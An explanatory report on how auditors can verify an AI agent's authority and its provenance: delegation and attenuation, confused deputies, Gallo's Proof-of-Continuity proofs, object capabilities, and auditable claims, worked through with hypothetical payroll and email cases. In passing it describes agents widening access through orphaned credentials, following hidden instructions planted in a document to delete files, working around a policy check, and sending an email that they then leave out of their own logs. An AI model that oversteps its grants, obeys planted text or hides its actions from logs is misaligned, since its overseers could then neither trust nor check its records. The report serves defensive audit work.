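# Verifying an AI agent's authority and provenance from its current credentials

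## Credentials, permissions and the history behind them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by acting in other systems, with little human supervision. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual cycle. The agent takes in instructions, gathers further context from other resources, processes the results, may act on them, and returns a response. An agent that handles expense claims might read a mailbox, query a database and write to a spreadsheet before anyone reviews what it has done.

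Other people's systems usually decide whether to accept an agent's request by checking a credential, which is something the agent presents to gain recognition or access, such as a token, a key or a signed certificate. A valid credential can settle whether a system will accept a request now. Whether someone with the right to grant that power gave it to the agent, and for what purpose, depends on the history. To an auditor, history means the ordered events that led to the present state, including grants, delegations, withdrawals and the agent's own actions.

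### How an agent reaches tools and data

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, such as database queries, file operations, command lines or APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another). The model outputs a structured call that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A host program executes the call and returns the result, which can change what the model does next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the moment of the tool call as its unit of analysis because that is when a plan first has an outside effect.

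Agents now reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The agent authenticates to an MCP server, which then makes its own authenticated request to the platform that holds the data. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), reported that MCP had not fully standardised this second request and that implementers often wrote their own solution. The platform's log may therefore show an auditor the server's identity rather than the agent's.

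### Who is calling, what it may do, and where the permission came from

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what the caller may do. South points out that when the caller is an agent, a service has to identify both the agent software and the human user behind it, and then capture what that user meant to delegate. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, stress that authentication or delegation may be necessary, but neither is enough to show that a specific request is authorized.

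The provenance of authority is the part of the history that shows where a permission came from. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, starts from the premise that no automated system generates its own authority. It can exercise only what a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, has passed to it. On that view, the origin of a permission determines whether its use is legitimate and which conditions attach to it.

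Permission and authority therefore need separate words. A permission is what a system will currently let a given agent do to a given resource. Authority is a permission together with an entitlement to use it, granted by someone who had the right to do so. An agent can have the permission without the authority if, for example, an administrator mistyped a name in a settings file. Usage of "authority" varies in the literature. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use it for the range of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce, while Bucci and Lu mean the legitimate right to act, which is closer to what an auditor is looking for.

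Security researchers also often use "provenance" to mean the origin of information, such as the web page or email from which an agent took a fact. This sense is distinct from the first, but both can affect the same decision. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a trusted directory may help an agent find the right recipient for a report, but the directory cannot authorize sending the report to anyone else.

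### Tokens, scopes, grants and delegation

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for letting one application use a person's data at another service. The person approves the access, an authorization server then issues an access token, and the application presents the token to the service that holds the data. A token is a small package of identity and security information, typically signed so that the recipient can detect tampering. Its scopes are short strings that name classes of operation, such as `files.read`. A grant is the recorded decision that gives the agent its permission. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant from an approval, by which they mean an explicit confirmation by a user or reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

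A scope leaves out much of what the grant specified. Surapani and colleagues note that a string like `files.read` carries no task purpose, no list of the relevant documents and no expiry tied to the end of the task. If a manager tells an agent to fix this month's overtime figures in the payroll folder, the folder's server receives roughly "may write to payroll". The rest of the instruction stays in an email, if it is recorded at all.

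*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard for trading one token for another, separates delegation from impersonation by whether the receiving service can distinguish the two parties. In delegation, B passes some of its authority to A, who acts under its own identity, and everyone understands that A is representing B. In impersonation, A acts as though it were B, and the service cannot distinguish A from B.

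*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), another draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, illustrates the difference with a night club that admits people who know their own secret code. A member who lends her code to a friend cannot withdraw the friend's access without changing her own code, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them entered. Similarly, when an agent runs under an employee's login, an auditor cannot tell which of them acted. This is apparently common. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite second-hand figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest on credentials inherited from humans. These figures may not be precise, but if they are roughly right, many auditors will get stuck trying to identify which agent acted before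 they can examine its provenance.

Proper delegation also follows a rule of attenuation, which means each step may keep or narrow the authority it received but never widen it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise some material, which should not inherit the assigning agent's right to change that material.

### The payroll folder

In a hypothetical example, an agent at noon has permission to write to a company's payroll folder and holds a valid token whose scope includes that permission. Its current task is to correct this month's overtime figures. Any of four histories could have led to this state.

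- H1: A manager approved the write access for the present task.
- H2: A manager approved it for a different task, which ended a month ago, and nobody withdrew it.
- H3: A second agent, which itself held only read access, passed on write access.
- H4: The agent had the right to edit the folder's access list (the record of who may do what there) and added its own entry.

H1 is what people usually assume when they see a valid token. H2 is probably the most common of the other cases, since it requires no attack or bug, only a manager busy with other things. Short-lived tokens don't prevent it, because the authorization server may issue a fresh token every hour for as long as the grant stands. The token in use at noon may then be minutes old even though the decision behind it was made more than a month ago. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated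 Systems* treats this kind of decay as a central part of the problem, because authority that was valid at issuance may no longer be valid when the action takes place.

In H3, attenuation failed at some point in the delegation chain. The second agent could not pass on an entitlement it never had, so the first agent received a permission without the authority to use it.

In H4, somebody gave the agent the right to edit the access list, perhaps so that it could add new payroll staff, and the system permitted every step the agent took. Whether that right let the agent add itself depends on the terms on which the agent received it. The access list will not contain those terms, and an ordinary log may not either, which makes H4 hard to judge. Bucci and colleagues describe a similar gap on a Linux machine, where Alice adds Carol to a file's access list because Bob asked her to. The log records Alice's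 edit but not Bob's request. An auditor of H4 would likewise find the agent's edit with no reason attached.

### Four questions for an auditor

People who ask whether an agent "was authorized" are often asking several questions at once. Answering them separately makes the payroll case easier to handle.

The token and the folder's current settings show what the agent can do now. They show the same permissions under all four histories, so examining the state at noon more closely will not reveal which history occurred.

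Establishing who granted a permission requires a record of the decision and some reason to believe that the person who made it had the right to. A name in a log is not enough by itself, since it may belong to whoever typed the change rather than whoever made the decision.

To decide whether a grant covers the present task, the auditor must confirm that the grant exists and compare its terms with a description of the task. In H2, the manager was entitled to approve write access, but she approved it for a different task.

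The question of what the agent did before is about its conduct, which can be bad even when the answers to the other questions raise no concerns. Under H1, the agent might have spent the morning using undisputed read access to copy salary data to an outside service, and the manager's approval would still be genuine.

| History | Can it write now? | Who granted write access? | Does the grant cover this task? | What did the agent do before? |
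|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Yes | The manager | Yes | Unknown without further records |
| H2 | Yes | The manager | No, the approved task has ended | Unknown without further records |
| H3 | Yes | A second agent with no write access to give | No valid grant exists | Unknown without further records |
| H4 | Yes | Nobody except the agent itself | Depends on the terms of its right to edit the list | Added its own entry; the rest is unknown |

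The tools for answering the later questions are less settled than those for the first. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to bind its actions to a human authorization.

### Why agents make these questions more pressing

None of the four questions is new. People who run company networks have long had to deal with forgotten permissions, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes the current identity problems with agents as largely the same ones that have plagued identity management for decades. But how much an auditor can safely guess has changed.

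A conventional service account is a login for a program rather than a person. An auditor can often guess correctly what its permissions are for and how they were used, because such an account runs a stable program against predefined resources, as Surapani and colleagues put it. If a payroll script only ever writes overtime totals, the auditor can learn most of its permission's purpose and past use by reading the code.

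An agent chooses its steps while it runs, so its code determines much less of what it will do. Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant that has to turn some records into a report. It can process them locally or disclose them to another party by sending them to a hosted service. Both routes finish the job, but permission for one need not cover the other. The NIST post warns that an agent may probe several paths towards its goal and may find orphaned credentials that widen its access. Such an agent could find and use the leftover permission in H2.

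Agents also tend to hold authority from several sources at once. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, considers a program that holds its own standing privileges and tokens from other parties, and that may use one of them for an unrelated request. Suppose an employee who may only read the payroll folder asks the agent to raise her overtime figure, and the agent makes the change using the manager's token. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program that a requester leads to use its authority for something the requester was not entitled to do. The folder's server receives a valid token and a well-formed request, exactly as it would if the manager had asked.

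Agents also pass work to one another. Surapani and colleagues describe how an orchestrating agent summarises the user's task and hands a sub-agent only part of it. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. The request passes authentication but is no longer linked to the user. How serious this is depends on the setting. South considers existing OAuth methods adequate when one organisation controls both the agent and the tools and the user is present while the agent works, but weaker when the work crosses organisations or continues after the user has left. Otsuka and colleagues also say OAuth handles a single hand-over well, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several.

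## Why a current permission does not show how it was obtained

A system that stores only current permissions does not record how they were obtained. Each change to an access list overwrites the previous version, and many different sequences of changes can produce the same list. An auditor who has only the current list therefore cannot tell which sequence produced it.

Let f(h) be the state in which a history h ends, and let Q be a yes-or-no property of histories, such as "a person granted this permission for the present task". An auditor can determine Q from the state if there is a rule g such that g(f(h)) = Q(h) for every history h. Such a rule exists exactly when any two histories that end in the same state have the same value of Q.

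Suppose the rule g exists and two histories end in the same state. Because g depends only on the state, it gives the same answer for both histories, so Q must have the same value for both. Conversely, if Q has the same value for all histories that end in a given state, the auditor can define g at that state as that value.

In the payroll example, all four histories end in the same state, but Q is true only of H1, in which a manager approved write access for the present task. Any function of the state, however elaborate, returns the same answer for all four histories, so it is wrong about H2, H3 and H4 if it returns "yes" and wrong about H1 if it returns "no".

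*Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) proves the same condition for authorization decisions and presents it as an instance of a standard fact about functions. The gap can fairly be described as "non-entailment", since a statement about current permissions does not entail one about how they were obtained. The term does not seem to be established, and neither that paper nor Gallo's earlier *Proof-of-Continuity* uses it.

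Even given the proof, an auditor who knows that nearly all write permissions at a company come from current approvals can reasonably guess H1. That guess relies on knowledge of the company. Each of the four histories would have produced exactly this state, so observing it does not change their relative odds.

Even frequent snapshots of the permissions can still miss a right that a program held only briefly. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program), a column for each object (such as a file), and the subject's rights in each cell. One of its example commands gives a program the right to read a file and removes it before ending. If the program started without the right, the table is the same before and after the command, even though the program held the right in between.

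### Gallo's proof for authorization checks

Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity* (July 2026) applies this reasoning to the software that admits or refuses a request. A privilege is a pair (o, r) of an operation o ∈ O and a resource r ∈ R, such as (write, payroll folder). Gallo adds a third coordinate, the lineage ℓ, which is the chain of causally linked steps that led to the request. An event (o, r, ℓ) is one use of a privilege within one such chain. The projection p drops the lineage, so p(o, r, ℓ) = (o, r).

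A policy A assigns each event e either 1 (admit) or 0 (refuse). Gallo calls a policy possession-based if its decision depends only on the event's privilege p(e) and not on its lineage, so that A(e) = B(p(e)) for some function B.

By Theorem 3, every possession-based policy gives the same verdict to two events with the same privilege and different lineages, e = (o, r, ℓ) and e′ = (o, r, ℓ′). Since p(e) = p(e′), we have A(e) = B(p(e)) = B(p(e′)) = A(e′).

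The payroll agent could use the manager's token to raise an employee's overtime figure because the employee asked, or to make the same change as a correction the manager asked for. The token and the requested operation are the same in both cases, so a policy that checks only those two things must allow both or refuse both.

By Theorem 4, any policy that admits e and refuses e′ must use some function g of the lineage for which g(ℓ) ≠ g(ℓ′). Gallo's examples of g include familiar protections such as timestamps, nonces (numbers used only once) and restrictions that tie a token to its context. This information can travel inside the token or beside it, as long as the policy uses it to make the decision.

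A check can read some of the lineage without reading the relevant part. For example, a nonce can show that two requests are distinct without showing which of them the manager caused. The July paper claims too much when it calls any g that reads some of the lineage "exactly a continuity mechanism". Gallo is more careful in the follow-up, saying that the theorem identifies the need for a finer observation but does not by itself establish that one step properly continues another.

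Theorem 5 says that no system can combine these properties:

- Lineage-invariant authorization: the decision depends on the privilege held and ignores the lineage.
- Authority-mixing-capable delegation: a program may hold authority of its own alongside the authority that came with a request.
- Confused-deputy safety: a request that starts without a privilege cannot cause a program to use that privilege from another source.

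For the proof, suppose a system has all of these properties. Some program then holds the privilege (o, r) from its own source while handling a request that lacks it. Suppose the request causes the program to try to use (o, r). Because the program holds the privilege and the check ignores lineage, the check allows the attempt as it would any proper use. This violates confused-deputy safety.

The argument depends on the unstated assumption that the program can use its own privilege for something. A system that refused every request would satisfy all the conditions. Gallo acknowledges in the follow-up that such a policy avoids false admissions but causes false rejections. A payroll system that rejected everything would be useless, so the theorem still matters in practice.

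Gallo considers it impractical to stop services from holding privileges of their own, and unsafe to accept confused deputies, so he gives up lineage-invariance. In his model, a request starts with an origin authority context C₀, the set of privileges that the principal selected for it. If Bob may read and write a book, he can start a request with only (write, Book). Each later step must satisfy two conditions:

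- Proof of Relationship, or PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁): step sᵢ₊₁ is a valid causal continuation of step sᵢ.
- Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ: the step carries no privilege that its predecessor lacked.

A chain has Proof-of-Continuity when every link meets both conditions, attenuation and PoR. Attenuation requires each step's privileges to be a subset of the previous step's. A privilege missing at the start therefore cannot appear later (Cₙ ⊆ C₀), and one that any step drops cannot return. PoR ties the steps to a single request. Without it, an agent could use authority from one job to serve an unrelated one, even if each job obeyed attenuation.

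### Hardy's compiler

The confused deputy got its name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Hardy calls his account of it in *The Confused Deputy* a "nearly true story". The compiler, the program that translates users' code, was in the directory SYSX and collected usage statistics in the file (SYSX)STAT. To let it write to that file, the staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX, including the company's billing file, (SYSX)BILL.

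Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user had learned the name (SYSX)BILL and supplied it. The operating system let the compiler open that file for output because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse every name in SYSX, because somebody with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody created another.

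Suppose a billing clerk who may write to (SYSX)BILL asks the compiler to put its output there, and then a stranger asks for the same thing. These requests provide the pair of events that Theorem 3 needs. Both events have the privilege (write, (SYSX)BILL). The operating system reads the compiler's licence and the file name, which are the same each time, so it must allow both or refuse both. C₀ includes the privilege only in the clerk's request, but that difference is in the lineage, which the operating system does not read.

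Gallo also has to explain why the compiler may write to (SYSX)STAT, since ordinary users couldn't write there either. He treats that write as housekeeping that originates with the compiler, so the user's C₀ does not restrict it. The stranger's case is different because the target was specified in the request, and the requester was not entitled to cause the write.

A person may be entitled to have something done without being able to do it directly. In Gallo's example, a payment gateway moves funds with banking authority that the customer never holds, and this is legitimate delegation because the customer was entitled to cause the payment. Similarly, an employee without write access to payroll may still be entitled to have a proven error corrected, so her lack of access does not by itself show that the agent's edit was improper. An auditor needs to know what she was allowed to request.

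Tymshare's fix was a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and state whether it was using its own authority or the user's. Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two hats, and that things other than files also required authority. An agent with authority from several sources has the same problem, and the text it reads can also influence which target it picks. In Gallo's example, an agent receives a request to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions to delete files. If C₀ holds only (summarize, d), the deletion cannot be a valid continuation, even if the agent has a token that permits it.

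### Holding a key and continuing a request

Some systems accept a token only after the caller proves that it controls a private key, which makes a stolen token much less useful. In the follow-up paper from September 2026, Gallo separates this proof from the question of lineage. Possess(x, k) means that executor x, the program carrying out a step, controls key k. PoR(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) means that step sᵢ₊₁ validly continues step sᵢ, and it does not follow from Possess(x, k). An agent can present the same key and token in two requests even though only one request started with the privilege to write.

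The paper gives an example in which even correctly limited privileges are not enough. A company requires each change to be approved by someone other than its proposer. Bob proposes a change, and a second process acting for Bob then tries to approve it with a valid approver's credential. The system should refuse, since Bob would be approving his own change, but it can do so only if it can determine on whose behalf the change was proposed.

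The follow-up also qualifies the July paper's strongest claim, that a confused deputy cannot occur as valid behaviour in the model. That result covers only steps that a system presents as part of the request's lineage. Hardy's compiler could still overwrite the billing file by starting a new lineage, as if the write were housekeeping. The July paper has no rule for when an executor may start a new lineage and leaves the problem to future work.

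Gallo fills the gap with two assumptions. Complete mediation means that every effect on a resource passes through the verifier. Causal attribution means that the system presents every effect caused by a request as a step of that request. If both hold, no request can cause an effect outside its C₀.

It is hard to establish what caused an agent's action. Suppose an employee leaves a note in a shared file today, and tomorrow a scheduled agent reads it and changes a payroll figure under its own authority. The note caused the change, but no message linked the employee's request to the agent's job. Gallo says his construction covers only explicit handoffs that a trusted component observes. It can miss influence that passes through databases, queues, caches and timers. Since agents often act on stored text that other people wrote, this is probably a large gap in practice.

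Gallo checked version 0.2.3 of PIC-X, an open-source implementation, on 25 September 2026. PIC-X ties each step to a fingerprint of the exact record before it and checks that authority does not grow, but it does not observe the handoff. Any program that has the required attestation, meets the contract and obtains the token can continue the lineage, whether or not anyone handed it the token. By Gallo's own account, the relationship then reduces to possession of an artifact, the situation the theory was meant to improve on.

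The model also assumes linear chains, in which each step has one predecessor. An agent that combines two people's requests into one report has two origins, and the model does not specify which C₀ should limit the result. Gallo mentions, but does not adopt, the conservative option of using only the privileges common to both. Both papers assume that nobody can forge the evidence of lineage, and the July paper excludes compromised validators from its scope. An auditor investigating a suspected break-in can't assume that the evidence is unforgeable or that the validator is uncompromised.

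### When the state does reveal the history

A current permission shows how it was obtained if the enforced rules allow only one way to obtain it. Harrison and colleagues describe a small system that starts with no files. A process that creates a file receives the right `own` over it. Only the owner can confer read, write or execute rights on that file, and no command transfers `own`. If Sam created the file Data and Joe can now read it, Sam must have conferred that right, because no other sequence of commands could have given it to Joe.

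The auditor learns that Sam granted the permission, but not why or when. Sam may have granted it a year ago for another job, or withdrawn it and restored it yesterday. A company could narrow the possibilities further by having the payroll server delete each permission when its task closes and accept a new one only from a manager who names an open task. Any permission that exists at noon must then have come from a manager's approval for a task that is still open. If the agent has only one open task, H1 is the only remaining possibility.

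That conclusion holds only if the server enforced those rules for the whole period. An administrator who edits the database directly or restores an old backup can produce a state the rules would never have allowed. An ordinary feature can have the same effect, as in H4. Once the agent can edit the access list, there is a second way to get write access, so the entry no longer shows that a manager approved it.

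A verifier can also infer how a permission was obtained when the credential carries a signed history. If the payroll token included the manager's signed approval, the task name and a record of every later transfer, H1 to H4 would produce different tokens. The proof of non-entailment would then not apply, because it requires the histories to end in the same observable state. Some attenuating tokens already carry part of a delegation chain.

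Gallo's construction records a chain of execution steps. A trusted component, which he calls a boundary, admits each step and signs a checkpoint. The checkpoint contains a fingerprint of the previous checkpoint, a commitment to the new step, the remaining authority and a profile of the program that carried out the step. Altering an earlier checkpoint would break its link to the next one.

A signature can show who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true to begin with. Gallo therefore makes the truth of the first checkpoint a separate assumption, one of seven that the construction depends on. Another is that the boundaries carry out their checks correctly. If a faulty form marks every request "approved by manager", a signed chain will preserve that error.

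With either kind of evidence, the auditor still has to investigate the issuer and the enforcement system instead of the agent's past. This may be easier, since one well-run server can support conclusions about thousands of permissions.

### The object-capability reply

Hardy's solution to the compiler problem uses capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorize their holder to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and each user supplies a capability for the place where debugging output should go. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no such capability to supply, so he cannot direct the compiler's output there just by naming the file.

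In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) trace the usual confused deputy problem to the separation of a resource's name from the authority to use it. One party supplies the name, another supplies the authority, and the program combines them. If the name and authority always arrive together, the request carries its own authority, and the check does not need to examine how that authority was obtained.

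Gallo accepts this for a single step and describes a capability invocation as a one-hop case of continuity. He objects when a program stores a capability and later uses it for a different request. A check then shows that the capability is valid, but not which request led to its use.

Gallo's objection is strong against many of the tokens that agents use today, but weaker against a carefully built object-capability system. Miller and colleagues distinguish object capabilities from a popular picture of capabilities as keys, which holders can copy and give to anyone. In an object-capability system, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, and it does so as part of a request, which helps the receiver keep track of what the capability is for. An ordinary bearer token is much closer to a key because it works for whoever holds it. Gallo allows for this difference in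 his follow-up by exempting any capability system that verifies an equivalent condition on lineage.

Object capabilities also limit what could have happened. A program can pass on only a capability that it holds, so H3, in which a read-only agent gave away write access, could not occur. H2 could still occur, because a capability that the manager supplied for last month's task keeps working until someone revokes it. An auditor who finds it today cannot tell from the capability alone that the task has ended.

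### Looking forward from a state instead of back

Harrison and colleagues ask whether any sequence of commands from a fixed set, starting from the present table of rights, could later give a subject a right that it should not get. They call this the safety problem and prove that no algorithm can solve it for every protection system.

Security can be much easier to decide for particular systems. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one primitive change, though they admit that such systems are not very realistic. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later reported two errors in the 1976 paper by Harrison and colleagues. One was in a proof about how hard this restricted case is. The proof wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic, which roughly means that removals of rights can be ignored. "Foundational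 Results", a chapter in the textbook *Computer Security*, describes another system from 1976, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, whose security can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

Predicting what can happen next and finding out how a permission arose are hard for different reasons. In the Harrison model, what can happen next depends only on the current table and the commands, so all the information needed is available, but no general method can always find the answer. When an auditor asks how a permission arose, the information may be missing. More computing power won't recover it, but a single reliable record might answer the question.

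A safety analysis can still help an auditor who knows the starting state. If the access list started empty and the analysis shows that an agent could then gain write access only through a manager's command, the auditor can infer that such a command produced the agent's current write access, provided the system's rules were followed. An analysis that starts from today's list cannot support this inference, because it takes the agent's existing permissions as given.

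Abadi and Fournet proposed history-based access control in *Access Control Based on Execution History* (2003). As Gallo describes it, the authority available to a computation depends on what has already executed. He shares that premise but contrasts his own model with checks that look back over past callers. In his model, each step passes a limited set of privileges forward to the next, including across separate services and delays. Theorem 4 gives no reason to prefer either design, since both let the access decision depend on lineage.

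### A past grant does not establish present authority

The reverse inference also fails, because a past approval does not show that the agent still has authority. A manager can properly approve access and later withdraw it. An auditor who finds a genuine approval therefore has to check what happened afterwards.

An agent's credential may look the same after its access is revoked. Miller and colleagues describe a case in which Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol that she can end later. She gives Bob a capability to a forwarder, which passes his messages to Carol through a second component that Alice controls. When Alice disables that component, messages from Bob and anyone he passed the capability to no longer reach Carol. They all still hold the capability, though, so a list of Bob's capabilities would be the same before and after.

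Gallo leaves withdrawal largely open. Designers of a working system would have to decide whether withdrawal blocks only future steps, invalidates outstanding continuations, or cancels the whole lineage. According to the follow-up, PIC-X 0.2.3 does not check for revocation. A checkpoint stays usable until its lineage expires or the service stops publishing the key that signed it. An agent could therefore present an unbroken, correctly signed chain back to the manager's approval while continuing a task she cancelled that morning.

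## Stating a claim about authority and deciding which records would settle it

An auditor should write down the exact claim before opening any log, because records that settle one question can be useless for another that sounds almost the same. For example, a signed chain can trace an agent's authority back to a manager's approval, but the auditor needs a record of cancellations to determine whether she has since withdrawn it.

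The statement "a person approves every external email" doesn't specify whether one approval can cover a batch of emails, which months the statement applies to, or where the approvals are on file. With wording this loose, someone checking the claim may interpret it to fit the available records. If the only approvals on file are clicks in a chat window, they may conclude that the company meant clicks all along.

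### The parts of an auditable claim

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when somebody has specified all of the following before the check begins:

- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period covered;
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule that turns the records into a verdict.

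The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague for any set of records to settle. A list of the records that would settle a claim should also name who can write to each one, because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it since.

Zhao also gives a decision rule for claims that every action in scope met a stated policy. The records contradict such a claim if they establish that even one genuine in-scope action broke the policy. When the breach is the absence of something, such as an approval, the auditor also needs to know that the log that should contain it is complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the approval may have been given but not recorded.

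The claim is supported only if there is evidence that the records capture every in-scope action and each of those actions conforms. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Without an "undecidable" verdict, the auditor would have to count every lost record for or against the company.

### The earlier framework for single actions

The idea of an undecidable verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Zhao co-wrote. Each finding covers one action, and a complete finding has the form V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the verdict (either "comply" or "violate"), r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration.

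Any of these can be missing even when the rest are intact. In one of their examples, a log shows that an agent queried customer records and then sent an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent then changed the content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Both logged actions are accurate, but the auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy throughout or found a way around it.

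Nian and colleagues also prove a result about missing fields. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide a policy. If some field in F is absent from every recorded step that could bear on the policy, the policy is undecidable from that log, however many events the log contains. They call this "not a deep result", but it matters a good deal for questions of authority. If the payroll company's approval form has no box for the task, a thousand complete approval records will not distinguish H1, in which the manager approved access for the present task, from H2, in which she approved it for an old one.

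Better records can be kept without adding much delay. The group's Aegis tool intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set, and had a false positive rate of 1.2% on 500 harmless calls. Its records identified the program that made each call but not the full delegation chain behind it, which an auditor of authority needs most. All the evidence in the paper comes from the group's own tools, and the group has not yet carried out a complete audit on a deployed system.

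They also propose an Auditability Card, a short form on which a developer discloses:

- which actions the system records;
- which phases it covers, such as approvals and retries;
- which policies an auditor can check mechanically;
- how much of the responsibility chain is available;
- what protects the records;
- what happens when logs are missing.

An auditor can use a completed card to see which records exist before settling on a claim that needs them.

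### One claim about March emails

Zhao works through a hypothetical case written for teaching. A firm's document agent is allowed to read one matter folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm says a person approves every external email. Under version 3 of its policy P-7, every external email with an attachment must be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file changes). A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and a grant the agent obtains on its own behalf does not count.

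The auditable version of the firm's claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met P-7, version 3. This is weaker than the firm's own sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts one approval for several documents going to the same recipient. The records that would settle it are the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

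Suppose the auditor first receives only the agent's configuration. It lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves a single outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The auditor can report that the agent has broader email permissions than its task requires. The auditor can't yet decide the March claim, because the configuration shows what the agent could send but doesn't record what it sent.

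The auditor then receives the logs, including records for an email labelled tx-19. The agent's log refers to grant g-5531. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that the user Alvarez approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with a matching hash it had computed itself. The auditor may conclude that tx-19 met P-7, because three separate systems produced consistent records. The claim about March still depends on all the other emails.

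Email tx-23 went to a press address, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat interface but no grant, and the server's log contains no grant that covers the email. If the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued such a grant, tx-23 violated the policy and contradicts the March claim.

The chat confirmation does not show that the email was authorized. In a draft on agent authorization, the IETF (2026), the main standards body for the internet, writes that confirmations an agent's software collects while it works "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be bound to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty, so the firm's own rule, P-7, decides the case. The auditor can say that the interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account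 and that no grant existed, though Alvarez may well have wanted the email to go out.

For tx-31, the agent's log contains neither a grant nor the identifier that would link the email to entries in other logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. No surviving record contains the required grant, but somebody may have approved one during the lost hour. The verdict on tx-31 is therefore undecidable, and reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor should report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

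Techniques for recovering missing evidence would not help much here. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in agents' text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. With all agent identifiers removed, the method still attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the output correctly, compared with at most 4.2% for the baselines. It may identify which agent wrote an email, but not whether anyone approved it.

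The agent's log is signed, passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the auditor cannot yet establish that the agent sent it, so it may be out of scope. The auditor cannot decide this case until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent the email.

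The overall verdict is "contradicted" because of tx-23, and the unresolved emails do not change it. Even if tx-23 had never been sent, the auditor could not have called the claim "supported", because that would have required matching every in-scope delivery in March to a grant.

### Two histories with the same records

An agent's own log cannot support the claim, for much the same reason that a current access list cannot show how a permission arose. Different histories can leave identical records, and Zhao's proof compares such histories.

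The model assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents one. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter those records. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

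In one possible history, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants, and logs them. In another, it also sends c without a grant and leaves c out of the log. The log is the same in both, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with c, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one without it, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

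From this argument Zhao derives three conditions on the evidence for a supported verdict.

Coverage means having evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. If a violating action could be added to any history without changing the independent records, no sound rule can ever return "supported". The usual remedy is to have a writer outside the agent's control record every relevant action. The auditor then compares that record with the agent's log in both directions. For email, the auditor looks for each gateway record in the agent's log to find omitted emails, and looks for each log entry in the gateway's records to find entries for emails that never left the firm.

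Authorization must be bound to the action's arguments, the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the file for an email. The proof compares the actual history with an alternative in which no person approved those values. If the independent records could be identical in both histories, they do not show that anyone approved the values. An approval logged only by the agent is therefore insufficient, as is an independently recorded approval for "send email" that names no recipient. According to Zhao, the minimum audit fields in the September version of the IETF draft leave this gap because they include the requested action but not its arguments.

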